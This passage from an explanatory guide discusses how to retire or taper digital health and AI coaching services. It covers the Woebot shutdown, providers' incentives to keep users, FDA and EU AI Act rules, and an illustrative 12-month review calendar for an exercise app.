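- **Offer a period of overlap.** Lai suggests archives, optional access to the old version, and ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new model. Two months with both models would let users move when it suits them, provided that the old one is safe.
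- **Say which model is answering.** In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever one the user had chosen. The switch may make the answer safer, but a user who doesn't know about it may wonder why their coach has suddenly become distant.

### Ending support for one person

Many behaviour support systems have no plan for when a user no longer needs them. In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) borrow one from psychotherapy, where therapist and client normally plan the ending together. Their main principle is to give full support at first and then gradually hand responsibility to the user. Their proposals are untested and focus on mental health. People will probably miss a walking reminder less than a chatbot they confide in.

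For John's walking prompts, a taper could work as follows:

1. The app asks whether he would like to try managing without prompts, and he chooses a start date. It records his average steps over the four weeks before that date.
2. For four weeks it sends half as many prompts, and asks him to plan his own walks.
3. For the next four weeks it sends none. The tracker keeps recording, and one button brings the prompts back.
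4. At the end, the app shows him both averages and asks what he wants to do.

The app could suggest restarting support if the user's daily average has fallen by 1,000 steps. If daily counts vary by 2,000 steps and are independent of each other, chance alone would cause a fall that large about 3% of the time. Four weeks is too short to show that a habit will last, since the effects of support can fade over months, so the app should offer another check after six months. It should not experiment in this way with reminders for essential medicine unless the user and their clinician agree.

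Users may make less effort if they know from the start that support will end. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but point out that fewer people drop out of time-limited psychotherapy than out of open-ended therapy. Nobody knows whether the same is true of software.

### Closing a whole service

Woebot was a chatbot that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported on 28 April that the company had announced by email that it would retire the app on 30 June. Users therefore had at least nine weeks' notice. They could download their conversations until the closing date, and the company promised to anonymise all account data after 31 July.

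The email did not make clear why the app was closing. New Atlas' *Therapy shock* noted that the company had not yet issued a public statement. In July the founder, Alison Darcy, told Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, that the app closed because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States.

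Nine weeks compares well with GPT-4o's two, but the arrangements had weaknesses. A user who first read the email in July could no longer download anything, even though the company's deadline for anonymising the data had not yet passed. Conversations are also hard to anonymise well, because a person may have described their employer, town and illness. Darcy had written in an earlier post that users could delete their data instantly by asking the chatbot. A closing service should offer the same choice, keep downloads open until the data are gone, and delete by default whatever it has no legal duty to keep.

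A full transcript is awkward to take to another service. Kelly and colleagues recommend a short summary of the user's goals, the skills they practised, their progress and a plan for difficult times. An exercise app could add any limits a physiotherapist has set, with dates, in a file that other apps can read.

Handing users over to human support is harder. HLTH reports that clinicians in three underserved rural communities recommended Woebot to teenagers with signs of depression or anxiety, under a three-year partnership that began in 2023 with a children's hospital. When such an app closes, the clinics need to know early enough to contact those patients. *Achieving health equity through conversational AI* warns that removing a chatbot can disrupt other systems and care that depend on it, especially for people from linguistically diverse communities. It recommends a defined termination period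 so that users and health professionals can prepare.

For users at high risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts, Kelly and colleagues advise a longer taper, earlier referral and, where possible, contact with a person. They acknowledge that many people use these tools because no clinician is available. The software therefore has to be able to detect a crisis, direct the user to a crisis line and explain the closure without help from staff.

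A gradual shutdown makes no sense if the product itself is dangerous. *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that Joe Braidwood closed Yara AI after deciding it was too dangerous. In a case like that, the team should stop the risky conversations at once and keep only fixed messages, downloads and referrals available through the notice period.

### The provider's interest in keeping users

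Suppose an app costs $10 a month. A user who forms a habit in four months and then leaves pays $40, while one who still relies on the app after a year has paid $120. The provider earns three times as much from the second user, although the app may have helped the first more.

The choice of measure can make this conflict worse. The algorithm in LowSalt4Life 2 learns from whether people open the app soon after a notification. Gonzalez and colleagues note that it may therefore send too few notifications in the final month, when successful users open the app less. They accept this because fewer notifications limit habituation and burden. A company with a commercial target for app use might respond to the same data by sending more notifications.

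But keeping users can be in their interests. Someone may need medicine reminders for life or simply enjoy having a coach, and many people who leave have given up. Users also lose if the provider runs out of money. Woebot's app was free, and it closed even though the company had raised $123 million. Kelly and colleagues would rather preserve some long-term access than close a service, however well the closure is planned.

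A provider can reduce the conflict by selling a programme of fixed length, followed by a cheap or free dormant mode that keeps the user's records and sends nothing unless asked. It can also survey people six months after they leave and count those who are still active as successes. A hospital or insurer that pays for the service can require both in its contract.

### What the law requires

In the United States, whether a product is regulated as a medical device depends mainly on what the provider says it is for. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease is not a medical device under federal law. Under its guidance on general wellness products, revised in January 2026, the FDA also does not intend to enforce device requirements for a low-risk product that links a healthy lifestyle to a lower risk of certain chronic diseases,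 where that link is well accepted. An app can therefore say that walking, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes. The policy does not cover an app that claims to treat depression or that calculates insulin doses.

If a product does need FDA authorisation, a significant software change can require a new application. If the provider includes a "predetermined change control plan" in its original application and the FDA authorises it, the provider can make the planned changes without applying again. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the changes and the methods for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. A plan could cover retraining an algorithm on new data within stated limits, but it would be much harder to write one for a future language model whose behaviour nobody can yet describe.

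Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies when the distortion impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Because the harm must be significant, a coaching system that quietly persuades a healthy user to drop from 150 active minutes to 60 might well be legal, so a team still needs its own limits on influence.

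The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how they perform throughout their lifetime. This duty can apply to AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. Under the Act's original timetable, it applies to those products only from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a further delay. EU medical device law already requires makers to monitor their products after sale. An ordinary exercise app is normally neither a medical device nor on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so this monitoring would be voluntary for its provider.

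The US and EU rules have both been changing, so a team should check the current texts with the FDA and in the EU's Official Journal before launch and at every annual review.

### A 12-month review calendar

The calendar below is for an exercise app that keeps a randomly chosen comparison group on a simple weekly reminder. Weeks count from launch. The thresholds are illustrative, and a team should set its own before it sees any results.

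| Review | Question | Measure | Illustrative threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Do people get what the system decided to send? | Prompts delivered as a share of those logged as sent | Below 98%, or anyone over their daily cap | Switch to the fixed schedule, repair the fault and mark the affected records |
| Week 4 | Is the support a burden? | Share of users who have muted the app | 5 percentage points above the comparison group | Halve the number of prompts and ask some users why they muted it |
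| Week 12 | Is the user model still right? | Goals and limits that users correct in a short check-in | More than 10% wrong, or any injury ignored | Correct the records, stop unsafe advice at once and check more often |
| Week 26 | Does the service help, and does it harm any group? | Active minutes and wellbeing of everyone who joined, including those who left | No gain over the comparison group, or any group of users 20 minutes a week worse off | Stop recruiting, get an independent review and return affected users to the earlier version |
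| Week 52 | Should the service continue, and who still needs it? | The same results after a year, and activity during a four-week break from prompts | A gain of less than 20 minutes a week, or users who keep 90% of their activity in the break | Replace a weak service with the simple reminder, and offer dormant mode to users who manage without prompts |

Serious harm should trigger action on the day someone reports it, even if no review is due. An update should restart the week 1 and week 4 checks for the people who receive it.

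The thresholds have to suit the size of the service. Suppose the prompts add no burden and 10% of users in each group mute the app. With 500 people in each group, chance alone will produce a gap of five percentage points in the wrong direction in about one review in 200. With 50 in each group, it will do so in about one in five. If a small service crosses a threshold at week 4, it should therefore phone a dozen users before changing anything.
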